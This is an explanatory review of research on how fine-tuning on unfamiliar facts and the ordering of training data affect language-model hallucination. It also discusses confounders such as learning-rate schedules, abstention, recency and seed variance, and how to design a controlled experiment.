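In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate, as several researchers had suspected. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

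To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts. For each prompt they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

| Group | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
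| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Every fine-tuning run used 6,142 examples, but the share of unknown ones varied. The researchers either stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised every example.

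The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. At the peak it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference. With longer training they did a lot of harm, as runs on a single group show:

| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, stopped early | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
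|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Only maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 fine-tuning passes on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. The base model had reliably answered these questions, and none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a regression. If K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the fine-tuning set, then

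accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

When half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question missing from the fine-tuning data, so training on where places are can cause errors about who founded a company.

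Early stopping avoids most of the damage, but it is harder to use when a developer trains on many tasks and performance on them peaks at different times. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

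A third option is to remove the unfamiliar facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) applied this to longer answers from Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. Its most effective method kept a claim in a training answer only if the base model could consistently recall it. This reduced false claims and improved the models' refusals, while largely preserving their general abilities.

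Both studies changed the content of the fine-tuning data, not the order of a fixed set of examples. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether the same unknown facts would have done less harm if the model had learned them in pretraining.

The original experiment used one model, but other models have shown the same result. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) repeated the experiment in *MoRFI* with seven mixtures of known and unknown facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of questions correctly after training only on known facts and 17.8% after training only on unknown ones. The figures were 36.0% and 19.1% for Gemma 2 9B, and 31.9% and 15.7% for Mistral 7B.

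### Does the model learn to guess?

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks when John Estes was born and gives the answer 1987. A model that has never encountered Estes can't retrieve the year, so the example may teach it to answer questions about unfamiliar names with any plausible year. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model's false answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. When those answers are "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer too.

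This explains errors about people the model has never encountered, but it doesn't fully explain why the model starts to get familiar facts wrong. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied that second kind of error in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well before fine-tuning. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on the known facts finished at 96%.

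Kaplan and colleagues then compared invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and places with random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused much more forgetting as their number grew, while the random labels caused almost none, even with a million new facts. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If learning to guess were the main cause, both kinds of name should have caused similar forgetting, because the model knew neither. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names.

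The two explanations are compatible. Kang and colleagues studied answers to unfamiliar questions, while Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning could train a model to guess about unfamiliar people and also damage its stored facts about familiar ones, much as new biographies displaced old ones in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues.

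Some of the damaged facts may still be in the model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many features, to find features that changed steadily as the share of unknown facts in the training data rose. Adjusting a single feature raised the accuracy of the Llama model trained on unknown facts from 17.8% to 23.8%. Across the three models, the best single adjustment closed between a fifth and two-fifths of the accuracy gap with the version trained on known facts. That version also got most of the recovered answers right, which suggests that fine-tuning had made some facts harder to retrieve without erasing them. However, the best adjustments pushed the features well past their levels in the version trained on known facts, so they may not simply reverse the original damage.

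#### Known facts first or last

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then trained the model on a mix of known and unknown facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. Accuracy on other known facts fell about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

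This sequence teaches the task before the new facts, but the improvement probably came from the penalty. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model also learned the question format first, because the unknown facts took longer to learn, and it still forgot.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, put known facts last in training. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the birth years, death years, majors and universities of invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they replaced all the fine-tuning examples for one type of fact, such as majors, with facts the model hadn't learned, accuracy on that type fell by more than half on average, even for people the model had already learned about. The model's attention to the person's name also fell when it produced the answer.

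The proposed remedy, KnownPatch, adds a small number of known facts near the end of training. This restored much of the model's attention to names and substantially reduced hallucination. However, KnownPatch changes the training data as well as its order, and it concerns the order of known and unknown facts, not of facts and skills.

Weaker attention may be an effect of changes elsewhere in the model. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the feed-forward layers, the model forgot as much as it did in ordinary fine-tuning. When they updated only the attention layers, it kept most of its old knowledge but learned only about 1% of the new facts.

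### Teaching the facts first

If unfamiliar answers cause the problem, a developer can make them familiar before teaching the task. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) do this with Prereq-Tune, a method described in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. It uses LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can train, freeze or remove without changing the original model.

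1. Train a "knowledge" adapter on the facts that the fine-tuning answers will need, with each fact worded in several ways.
2. Freeze that adapter and train a second, "skill" adapter to perform the task, such as writing a biography.
3. Remove the knowledge adapter and use the original model with only the skill adapter.

For long answers, the training data is entirely invented. Several knowledge adapters learn different facts about the same person. One might learn only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only the birthplace. The skill adapter has to produce the biography that matches whichever knowledge adapter is attached, so it learns to use the facts stored in the model at that moment.

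Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B. Their most informative comparison used the same invented data without the first stage:

| Fine-tuning method | Correct claims in biographies | Claims per biography | Correct claims in medical answers | Correct short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Invented data, no first stage | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
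| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

In biographies, about 55% of claims were false with Prereq-Tune, 67% with ordinary fine-tuning and 85% without the first stage. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning came mostly from leaving out false claims. Multiplying the averages gives about 9 false claims per biography with Prereq-Tune and 14 with ordinary fine-tuning, and about 7 correct ones with either. Prereq-Tune also did best when Liu and colleagues compared models that wrote the same number of claims. On short questions, the improvement was only 1.5 percentage points.

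Prereq-Tune changes much more than the order of training. It adds a stage of training, keeps facts and skills in separate weights, freezes one set while training the other, and discards the facts at the end. The comparison without the first stage removes all of these at once, and no run used both stages in the opposite order.

Another of their tests suggests that the separation matters. With the knowledge adapter removed, the model answered 4% of questions about the invented people in its training data, about the same as a model that had never seen them. A model fine-tuned directly on the invented data answered 58%. So the skill adapter had learned the task while storing almost none of the facts. Since the model no longer has the facts from the first stage when it answers users, the benefit can't come from knowing more.

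### Teaching question answering first

Developers usually update a model by training it on new documents and then on questions and answers. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reversed this order and called the method pre-instruction-tuning. They reasoned that documents bury facts in complicated text. For example, an article about the film *Oppenheimer* may mention that Jennifer Lame handled the editing without repeating the film's name. A model that has already learned to answer "who handled the editing of Oppenheimer" may be better at picking out such details in other articles.

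Researchers trained Llama-2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. Llama-2 had little prior knowledge of most of these films. In the standard method, they trained the model on all the articles and then on questions about 1,720 of them. In pre-instruction-tuning, they trained it on those questions and their articles together, and then on the 256 test articles. All the test questions were about those 256 articles.

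The 7-billion-parameter model answered 30.3% of the test questions correctly with the standard method and 45.4% with pre-instruction-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model improved from 46.4% to 62.7%. The models also saw the practice questions three times in pre-instruction-tuning but only once in the standard method. The smaller model scored 39.4% when trained on everything mixed together, so part of the improvement did not require putting the questions first.

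Jiang and colleagues better isolated the effect of order in another experiment with the smaller model. They kept the same practice questions and articles, used each three times, and varied only whether a question came before or after its article. The test articles always came last.

| Arrangement of the practice data | Questions before articles | Articles before questions |
|---|---|---|
| All repeats of an example grouped together | 38.2% | 27.2% |
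| Three passes through all the examples | 45.9% | 43.2% |

Putting questions first gave better results in both arrangements, by 11 percentage points in one and 2.7 in the other. The smaller gap is more relevant to ordinary training, where a model usually sees the whole dataset before any example repeats. A questions-only stage also worked better before the mixed stage (48.1%) than after it (44.4%).

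Jiang and colleagues' results are good evidence that order affects how well a model learns from later documents, but they don't measure hallucination. The researchers counted exact matches with the right answer, so a wrong name and an abstention both score zero. They also noticed that training Llama-2 long enough to learn the new articles made it forget some older facts.

#### Mixing questions into pretraining

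A third possibility is to teach facts and question answering together. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They also trained the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. In one version the training questions were part of pretraining, and in the other they came afterwards, in fine-tuning.

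A companion part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that when pretraining included only one biography of each person, models trained on the questions afterwards answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Models trained on biographies and questions together answered more than 85% correctly. But when pretraining included several biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, models trained on the questions afterwards answered 96.6% correctly. Varying the biographies can therefore make up for teaching the facts first.

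Mixed training also changes the balance of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li used eight parts questions to two parts biographies, and found that a higher share of questions improved the results. The models first learned facts from the questions. Only later did they link these facts to the biographies and begin to answer questions about people whose questions were not in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test and consider it less practical than fine-tuning on questions afterwards.

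### Do the results conflict?

Prereq-Tune teaches facts first and pre-instruction-tuning teaches question answering first, yet both beat the usual method. They use facts for different purposes. Prereq-Tune teaches the model the facts in the fine-tuning answers so that it doesn't learn to write claims it can't support, and then discards those facts. The test counts false claims about real people, whom the model can know about only from its training before Prereq-Tune. In pre-instruction-tuning, the model learns the tested facts from the last set of documents, and the test counts how many it can recall.

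A conflict remains because nobody has applied both tests to the same models. If Llama-2 trains on a question about a film's editor before it has seen the article, the answer is unfamiliar. According to Kang and colleagues, such examples teach a model to guess, and Gekhman and colleagues found that learning them damages older knowledge. The main tests of pre-instruction-tuning covered only films in the training documents. A model trained this way might answer more questions about those films correctly and also name an editor more readily for a film it has never encountered.

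The best order may therefore depend on the goal. Training on questions before documents seems better for absorbing new documents. To teach a task without encouraging hallucination, developers should fine-tune on answers the model has already learned, either by training it on the missing facts first or by removing those facts from the fine-tuning data.

### Correcting facts before post-training

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026; a different Liu from the one behind Prereq-Tune) apply a post-training method to a base model. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones, so a model asked about an obscure place gives an answer that is popular for that kind of question. For example, Yungay is the capital of Yungay Province in Peru, but it ranked only 29th among a model's 50 most probable answers.

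The method collects wrong answers that the model often gives to each kind of question and pairs each with the right answer. It then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. At the same time, ordinary next-token training raises the probability of the right answer itself.

Combining next-token training with DPO raised the Qwen3-4B base model's accuracy from 13.1% to 37.7% on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. Next-token training alone gave 30.0%. DPO alone lowered accuracy to 9.7%, probably because it can widen the gap between two answers by making the wrong one less likely without making the right one more likely. The combination worked better than either method alone, but these comparisons don't test whether timing matters.

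For timing, the researchers applied the same method to the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B:

| Question set | Version of the model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Base | 13.1% | 37.7% | 24.6 points |
| PopQA | Post-trained | 10.7% | 33.2% | 22.5 points |
| Wikidata questions | Base | 20.7% | 46.2% | 25.6 points |
| Wikidata questions | Post-trained | 18.1% | 41.6% | 23.5 points |

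Intervening earlier increased the gain by only about 2 percentage points. The base model also started with higher accuracy, and it was not given the usual post-training afterwards, so the result does not show whether the benefit would last. Despite the method's name, the training took place after ordinary pretraining.

The accuracy figures may mostly reflect memorisation. The paper describes no separate test questions, so the models appear to have trained on the same facts they were tested on. On two exams covering many subjects, the method left Qwen3-4B's scores almost unchanged, at 52.0% instead of 52.4% on MMLU and 49.1% instead of 50.8% on CEval. It therefore did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but these scores don't show that it made the model more accurate about other facts. The column labelled "HR" reports the "hit ratio", the share of questions for which at least one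 of 50 candidate answers was right, not the hallucination rate.

### Easy-to-hard training on hallucinated answers

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) tested a curriculum that used hallucinated answers as the rejected examples in DPO. A separate fact-checking model scored how well the source text seemed to support each false answer. Training started with falsehoods that were easy to spot and moved on to more convincing ones.

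Pandit and colleagues gave the model a question, some context and an answer, and had it classify the answer as factual or hallucinated. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that it flagged).

| Model | Test | F1, random | F1, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | MedHallu | 52.8% | 66.4% |
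| Llama-3.2 1B | HaluEval | 44.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | MedHallu | 69.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | HaluEval | 63.1% | 75.3% |

The smaller model's results are much weaker than they look. After the curriculum, its accuracy on MedHallu, a medical test, was only 52.7%. Its F1 and its precision of 51.1% imply that it caught about 95% of the hallucinated answers, but only by flagging roughly nine in ten of all answers. If half the answers are hallucinated, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 66.7%. The larger model's result is more convincing, with an accuracy of 78.2% on the same test.

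Pandit and colleagues describe the alternative to the curriculum as random selection of the false answers, so the two versions may have differed in their examples as well as their order. A model that is good at detecting hallucinations can also still hallucinate in its own answers. The researchers didn't test whether the curriculum made the models' own answers more truthful, so the F1 scores don't measure the effect of training order on how often a model hallucinates.

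## What else could explain a lower rate after a change of order?

Suppose a developer retrains a model on the same documents in a new order, and its hallucination rate falls from 30% to 15%. The model may have learned more facts because of the new order. But a new order often comes with other changes, called confounders, and any of them could also explain the fall.

### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training update. In its simplest form, training changes the weights θ at step t by

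θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate and gₜ is the gradient, which depends on the current batch of text. Most developers lower the learning rate during training. If it falls in a straight line to zero, the first tenth of training gets 19% of the summed learning rate and the last tenth gets 1%. Moving encyclopedia articles from the start to the end therefore also changes how strongly the model learns from them.

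Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of web text. They scored the documents for quality and compared a random shuffle with an order that ran from low quality to high. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order reached a much lower loss on held-out text. With a decaying rate, most of this advantage disappeared, and it shrank further as the decay became longer or steeper. Average scores on eight benchmarks also depended on the schedule:

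| Learning-rate schedule | Shuffled | Low to high quality | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay over the whole run (cosine) | 49.13% | 49.73% | +0.60 |
| Constant, then decay near the end | 50.56% | 50.34% | −0.22 |
| Constant, averaging the last six checkpoints | 49.94% | 50.95% | +1.01 |

Using one learning-rate schedule for both data orders can favour one of them. The sorted data worked best when the final learning rate was about a third of its peak, while the shuffled data worked best when it was close to zero. A researcher who used only the schedule that ended near zero might conclude that order makes no difference.

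Changing the learning-rate schedule can change which of two data orders works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs in which the amount of specialised data stayed fixed while its timing varied. In one set, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, 10% of them mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, introducing the mathematics early, mixed with web text, gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving it for the end gave the lower loss.

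Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, saw a similar interaction when they raised the share of curated text, such as books and encyclopedias, in the last 10% of training. The extra curated text produced the best average score of their four runs, 38.10, when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell, but it slightly lowered the score under cosine decay. They suggest that the cosine schedule's learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture. This is weaker evidence about order, because they increased the proportion of curated text instead of moving a fixed amount of it.

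#### Why the summed learning rate is not enough

The summed learning rate suggests that data at the start of training should matter most, but later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the combined effect by plotting a finished model's loss on each training batch against the point in training when the model saw that batch. This re-evaluation curve would be flat if the model retained every batch equally well.

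They then checked whether the lowest point on the curve was the best position for valuable data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters and put 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. Under all three schedules, the position that gave the best performance on similar text matched the lowest point on the curve. When the learning rate dropped abruptly to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best position was before the drop. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the lowest point was slightly before the end, even though the summed learning rate there is tiny.

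An earlier paper from the same group helps explain this. In *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), the final weights are treated as a weighted mix of all the updates. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, shrinks the existing weights slightly at every step, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and a setting called weight decay, λ. Update i therefore contributes a share of

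cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ),

where T is the last step. Take a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and a linear decay to zero. Ignoring the short warm-up at the start, the first tenth of training contributes about 1% of the final mix and the last tenth about 5%. The largest contribution, about 19%, comes from the seventh tenth.

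Even these shares don't fully determine what a model retains, because later training can move the weights so far that an old update no longer helps with the text that produced it. Bergsma and colleagues compared two 3.9-billion-parameter models with identical shares, one trained from scratch and the other from an existing checkpoint, and found that their re-evaluation curves had different shapes. The team's formula for predicting the curve therefore gives less weight to early updates.

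The same analysis offers an explanation for a result from Meta, where training on a set of school mathematics problems at the end of pretraining greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but not the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model's final stage lasted only about three updates, with a learning rate close to zero, so the model could retain very little. The result therefore doesn't show that large models fail to benefit from late data.

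If two runs use the same decaying learning-rate schedule and differ only in order, the order caused any real difference between them. But it may have lowered the hallucination rate only by giving some documents more influence. In that case, a shuffled run that repeats those documents might have the same benefit, and the result would not be evidence that learning fluency first causes hallucination.

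To check whether the learning rate explains a drop in hallucination, researchers can train with each order under both a constant and a decaying learning rate, and tune the final learning rate separately for each order. They also need to control the batch size, which affects how much noise each update contains. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that high-quality data belongs at the end of training if the batch size is constant, but that its position makes no difference under one particular plan for changing the batch size.

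These learning-rate studies show that order and learning rate interact in their effects on loss and general ability. None of them measured hallucination, but the same could easily be true of factual recall.

### Abstention

A model can also hallucinate less because it answers fewer questions. In the table, a tester asks 1,000 questions to a model trained in the original order and to one trained in a new order. The last column shows what would happen if software randomly withheld half of the original model's answers.

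| | Original order | New order | Original order, half the answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Abstained | 300 | 450 | 650 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 43% | 27% | 43% |

The new order halves the hallucination rate, but the model gives no more correct answers than before. Users still benefit because the model now withholds 150 answers that would have been wrong. But the new order has changed when the model answers, and the developer might have achieved the same change with a different prompt or a confidence cut-off. Withholding answers at random can also halve the rate, although the remaining answers are no more reliable than before.

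#### Forcing an answer

To compare the models' knowledge, the tester can repeat the questions each model declined and require a best guess. Suppose the original model answers 30 of its 300 declined questions correctly and the new one answers 30 of its 450 correctly. Both now have 430 correct answers, so the new order has not increased the model's knowledge of the tested facts. If the new model instead got 100 right, its total would be 500, and the higher abstention rate would have hidden a gain in knowledge.

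Some forced answers will be lucky guesses, especially on true-or-false questions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) corrects for this by assuming that a model gets every answer it knows right and has a 50% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If P is its accuracy on the forced answers, the share it knows is 2P − 1. An accuracy of 66% would mean it knew 32% of the answers, the paper's average estimate for the abstentions it examined. The correction matters less for birthdays, where a random guess is almost never right.

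Answering more questions also raises the minimum number of errors. If a model can get at most 430 of the 1,000 questions right, it must get at least 270 wrong if it answers 700, and at least 120 wrong if it answers 550. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves a similar limit for models that spend more computation on a question without receiving new information.

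#### Comparing models at the same answer rate

Forcing a model to answer every question shows how many it can get right, but not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To measure that, the tester can rank the answers by confidence, withhold the least confident first and plot the number of correct answers that remain against the number of wrong ones. If the models trained in the old and new orders lie on the same curve, the new order has only changed how often the model declines to answer. If the new model gives more correct answers for the same number of wrong ones, it has improved.

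*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang of the curriculum study) uses a version of this comparison. It compares methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. In the example above, the original model answers 700 questions and the new one 550, so the tester would withhold the original model's 150 least confident answers. If all 150 are wrong, the two models perform identically. If 50 of them are right, the original model has 350 correct answers and 200 wrong ones left. Its error rate is then 36%, against 27% for the new model, so the new model must be better at recognising its own mistakes.

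Zhang and colleagues also split the error rate r among the answers given into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is the coverage. G_ans is the net number of answers the new model corrects (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions it answers. G_dis is the share of the questions it abstains on that the original model would have got wrong. In the example, r₀ is 0.57, c is 0.55 and G_dis is 420/450. G_ans is zero because no answer has changed from wrong to right, and the formula gives the 27% in the table.

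This analysis can change how we interpret a result. Zhang and colleagues applied it to TruthRL, which rewards abstention above wrong answers, on three models and three question sets. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model would have got wrong. Adding a confidence cut-off to the original model gave a similar figure, 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, although its reward was designed to teach abstention.

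A model can also become more accurate on the questions it attempts without answering more questions correctly overall. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes post-training that raised a model's accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell slightly. The higher accuracy on attempted questions therefore doesn't show that the model learned many new facts.

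### Changed data or repetition

A new training plan may add documents or repeat some more often than others, as in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues and by Miao and Kearns. Any improvement may then come from the data rather than its order.

A small change in the data can have a large effect on benchmark scores. Li and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint with two mixtures that differed only in whether they included 7% instruction data (example prompts with responses). Adding it raised the score on the MMLU exam from 43.75% to 51.21% but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, from 63.21% to 57.80%. If a developer introduced such examples late in training and described the change as a curriculum, readers could mistake an effect of new data for an effect of order. Instruction examples could also change the hallucination rate by teaching the model when to abstain.

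Stopping early causes the same problem. Halfway through an easy-to-hard run, the model has trained on only the easier documents, while a model in a shuffled run has trained on documents of all difficulties. Researchers can rule this out by counting how often each run used each document and comparing the models only after the counts match. If a run has to stop early, the reshuffled-subset control from the curriculum study helps.

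### Source mix over time

Even if both runs use every document equally often, a sorting rule can move whole sources earlier or later in training, as Elgaar and Amiri found. A lower rate on medical questions might then come from when the medical abstracts appeared in training rather than from the difficulty of their words.

The stage at which a source appears may matter for other reasons. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the contributions of different kinds of text change during training, in broadly the same way across seeds. Sudden changes of source can also disrupt training. Some models in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* were mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. After an abrupt switch towards mathematics, tokens were temporarily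 spread much less evenly among the experts. A gradual change largely avoided this.

Reordering documents can also change when the model sees each source, which could itself lower the hallucination rate. Sorting documents only within each source, and keeping each source's share constant throughout training, removes this confounder. If the reduction then disappears, it probably came from moving the sources.

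### Recency of the tested facts

Models tend to remember recent facts better, so a test can favour an order that places its facts near the end. Suppose 20% of a model's facts come from Wikipedia and a new order moves Wikipedia to the end of training:

| Share of questions answered wrongly | Original order | Wikipedia last |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts (20%) | 60% | 40% |
| All other facts (80%) | 30% | 35% |
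| Overall | 36% | 36% |

A test built from Wikipedia would show a drop of 20 percentage points, although the model makes just as many errors overall.

Recency may also explain part of Luo and colleagues' result with a constant learning rate. Their held-out text was high-quality, so the low-to-high order ended with documents similar to it. When they reversed the order, the loss rose as training moved towards low-quality text. They suggest that the growing mismatch between the training text and the held-out text is the likely reason, so a constant learning rate doesn't remove the effect of recency.

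For a fair test, researchers should draw facts from every source and every part of training, and report the error rate separately for early, middle and late facts. They can also keep some facts at the same positions in both runs. If the error rate falls on those facts too, recency alone can't explain the drop.

### Choice of checkpoint

Two training orders can produce similar final models but get there at different speeds. In the curriculum study by Zhang and colleagues, sorted data sped up progress mainly in the early and middle parts of training. A comparison halfway through training could therefore show a large gap in hallucination rate that closes by the end.

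Scores can also jump without any change in the data. The MMLU score of Li and colleagues' 1.9-billion-parameter model stayed near 26% for the first trillion tokens of training, then rose to about 33% over the next 200 billion. The data mixture and learning rate were constant, and the team could not explain the jump. If a new order only made such a jump happen earlier, a comparison at 1.1 trillion tokens would exaggerate the benefit of that order.

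Choosing the best checkpoint from each run also biases the comparison towards the run whose scores fluctuate more. Researchers should compare both runs at the same number of training tokens, chosen before they see the results. They can reduce the remaining noise by averaging scores over the last few checkpoints, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) does when it estimates differences between runs.

### Chance differences between seeds

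A seed usually fixes both the model's random starting weights and the random order of its data, and changing either one changes the result. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures the two effects separately in models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. One random order can therefore beat another by about as much as one set of starting weights beats another, even if neither order is better in general.

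Results also vary between runs of larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The paper's special first training stage raised this average in all three seeds. But word-for-word recall of text improved in two seeds and declined slightly in the third, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported either result. Two of the three differences in the table from Luo and colleagues are no larger than about half a point, which is the spread among the three ordinary runs here.

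Occasionally a training run goes badly wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, using nine new seeds for each of five sizes, and identified some of the runs as outliers. If the shuffled baseline happened to be such a run, almost any new order would seem to lower the hallucination rate.

The remedy is to compare several runs of the new order with several different shuffles. Researchers also need to check what their seeds control. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, changing the seed altered the starting weights but not the data order. According to the paper, the reported variation is therefore probably too small.

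### Later post-training

Most users see a model only after post-training, which can create or erase a difference in hallucination rate between two base models. In the TruthRL experiments, changing only the reward affected Llama's hallucination rate more than most plausible changes of pretraining order would.

Post-training can also reverse the ranking of two base models. *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano et al., 2026) compared models pretrained with and without learning-rate decay. Decay usually improves results at the end of pretraining, but the models trained without it performed better after fine-tuning. Data order could have a similar effect, so a curriculum that looks useless in the base model might help the finished chatbot, or the reverse.

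Post-training may explain a lower rate even if both models get the same recipe. Some methods teach a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong, so two base models with different knowledge would get different training examples, and one might learn to abstain more often. Researchers should therefore post-train both models on identical examples, repeat this with several seeds, and measure hallucination rates before and after. If the rates differ only afterwards, the pretraining order may have changed how the model responds to post-training, but it didn't directly lower the base model's hallucination rate.

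### Why two released models can't settle the question

Suppose one company's chatbot has half the hallucination rate of another's, and its developer says it was trained with a curriculum. The two models will also differ in their training documents, size, learning rate and post-training, and probably in how readily they abstain. With only two models and so many differences between them, no statistical adjustment can determine how much of the gap is due to order. That would require the score of the same model trained in another order, which more disclosure about these two models wouldn't provide.

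Comparisons between successive models from one company have the same problem, since developers rarely change only one thing between releases. Even a deliberately matched pair may differ in something other than order. Li and colleagues released two base models with the same size and training schedule, one with instruction data in its final stage and one without. Their average scores were 64.92 and 50.61, but the gap reflects a change of data, not order. Two models that differed only in order would be a controlled experiment, but with one run of each order, the gap between them could still be due to chance.

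## What experiment would show that order changed the rate?

A convincing experiment would train many models from scratch, change only the order of their data, and compare average hallucination rates. None of the studies described so far did all of this, although several did useful parts of it.

### The quantity to estimate

Let H(r, s) be the hallucination rate of a model trained with ordering rule r and seed s. The effect of using rule A instead of rule B is

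Δ = E[H(A, s)] − E[H(B, s)],

where E means the average over seeds. If models average 38% with rule A and 40% with rule B, Δ is −2 percentage points. Both sets of models need the same training examples, the same number of repetitions of each, the same amount of computation and the same later training.

The definition is based on rules because one rule can produce many orders. "Shuffle at random" gives a different order with each seed, and "put the facts last" doesn't specify the order of the facts. We average over seeds so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky order.

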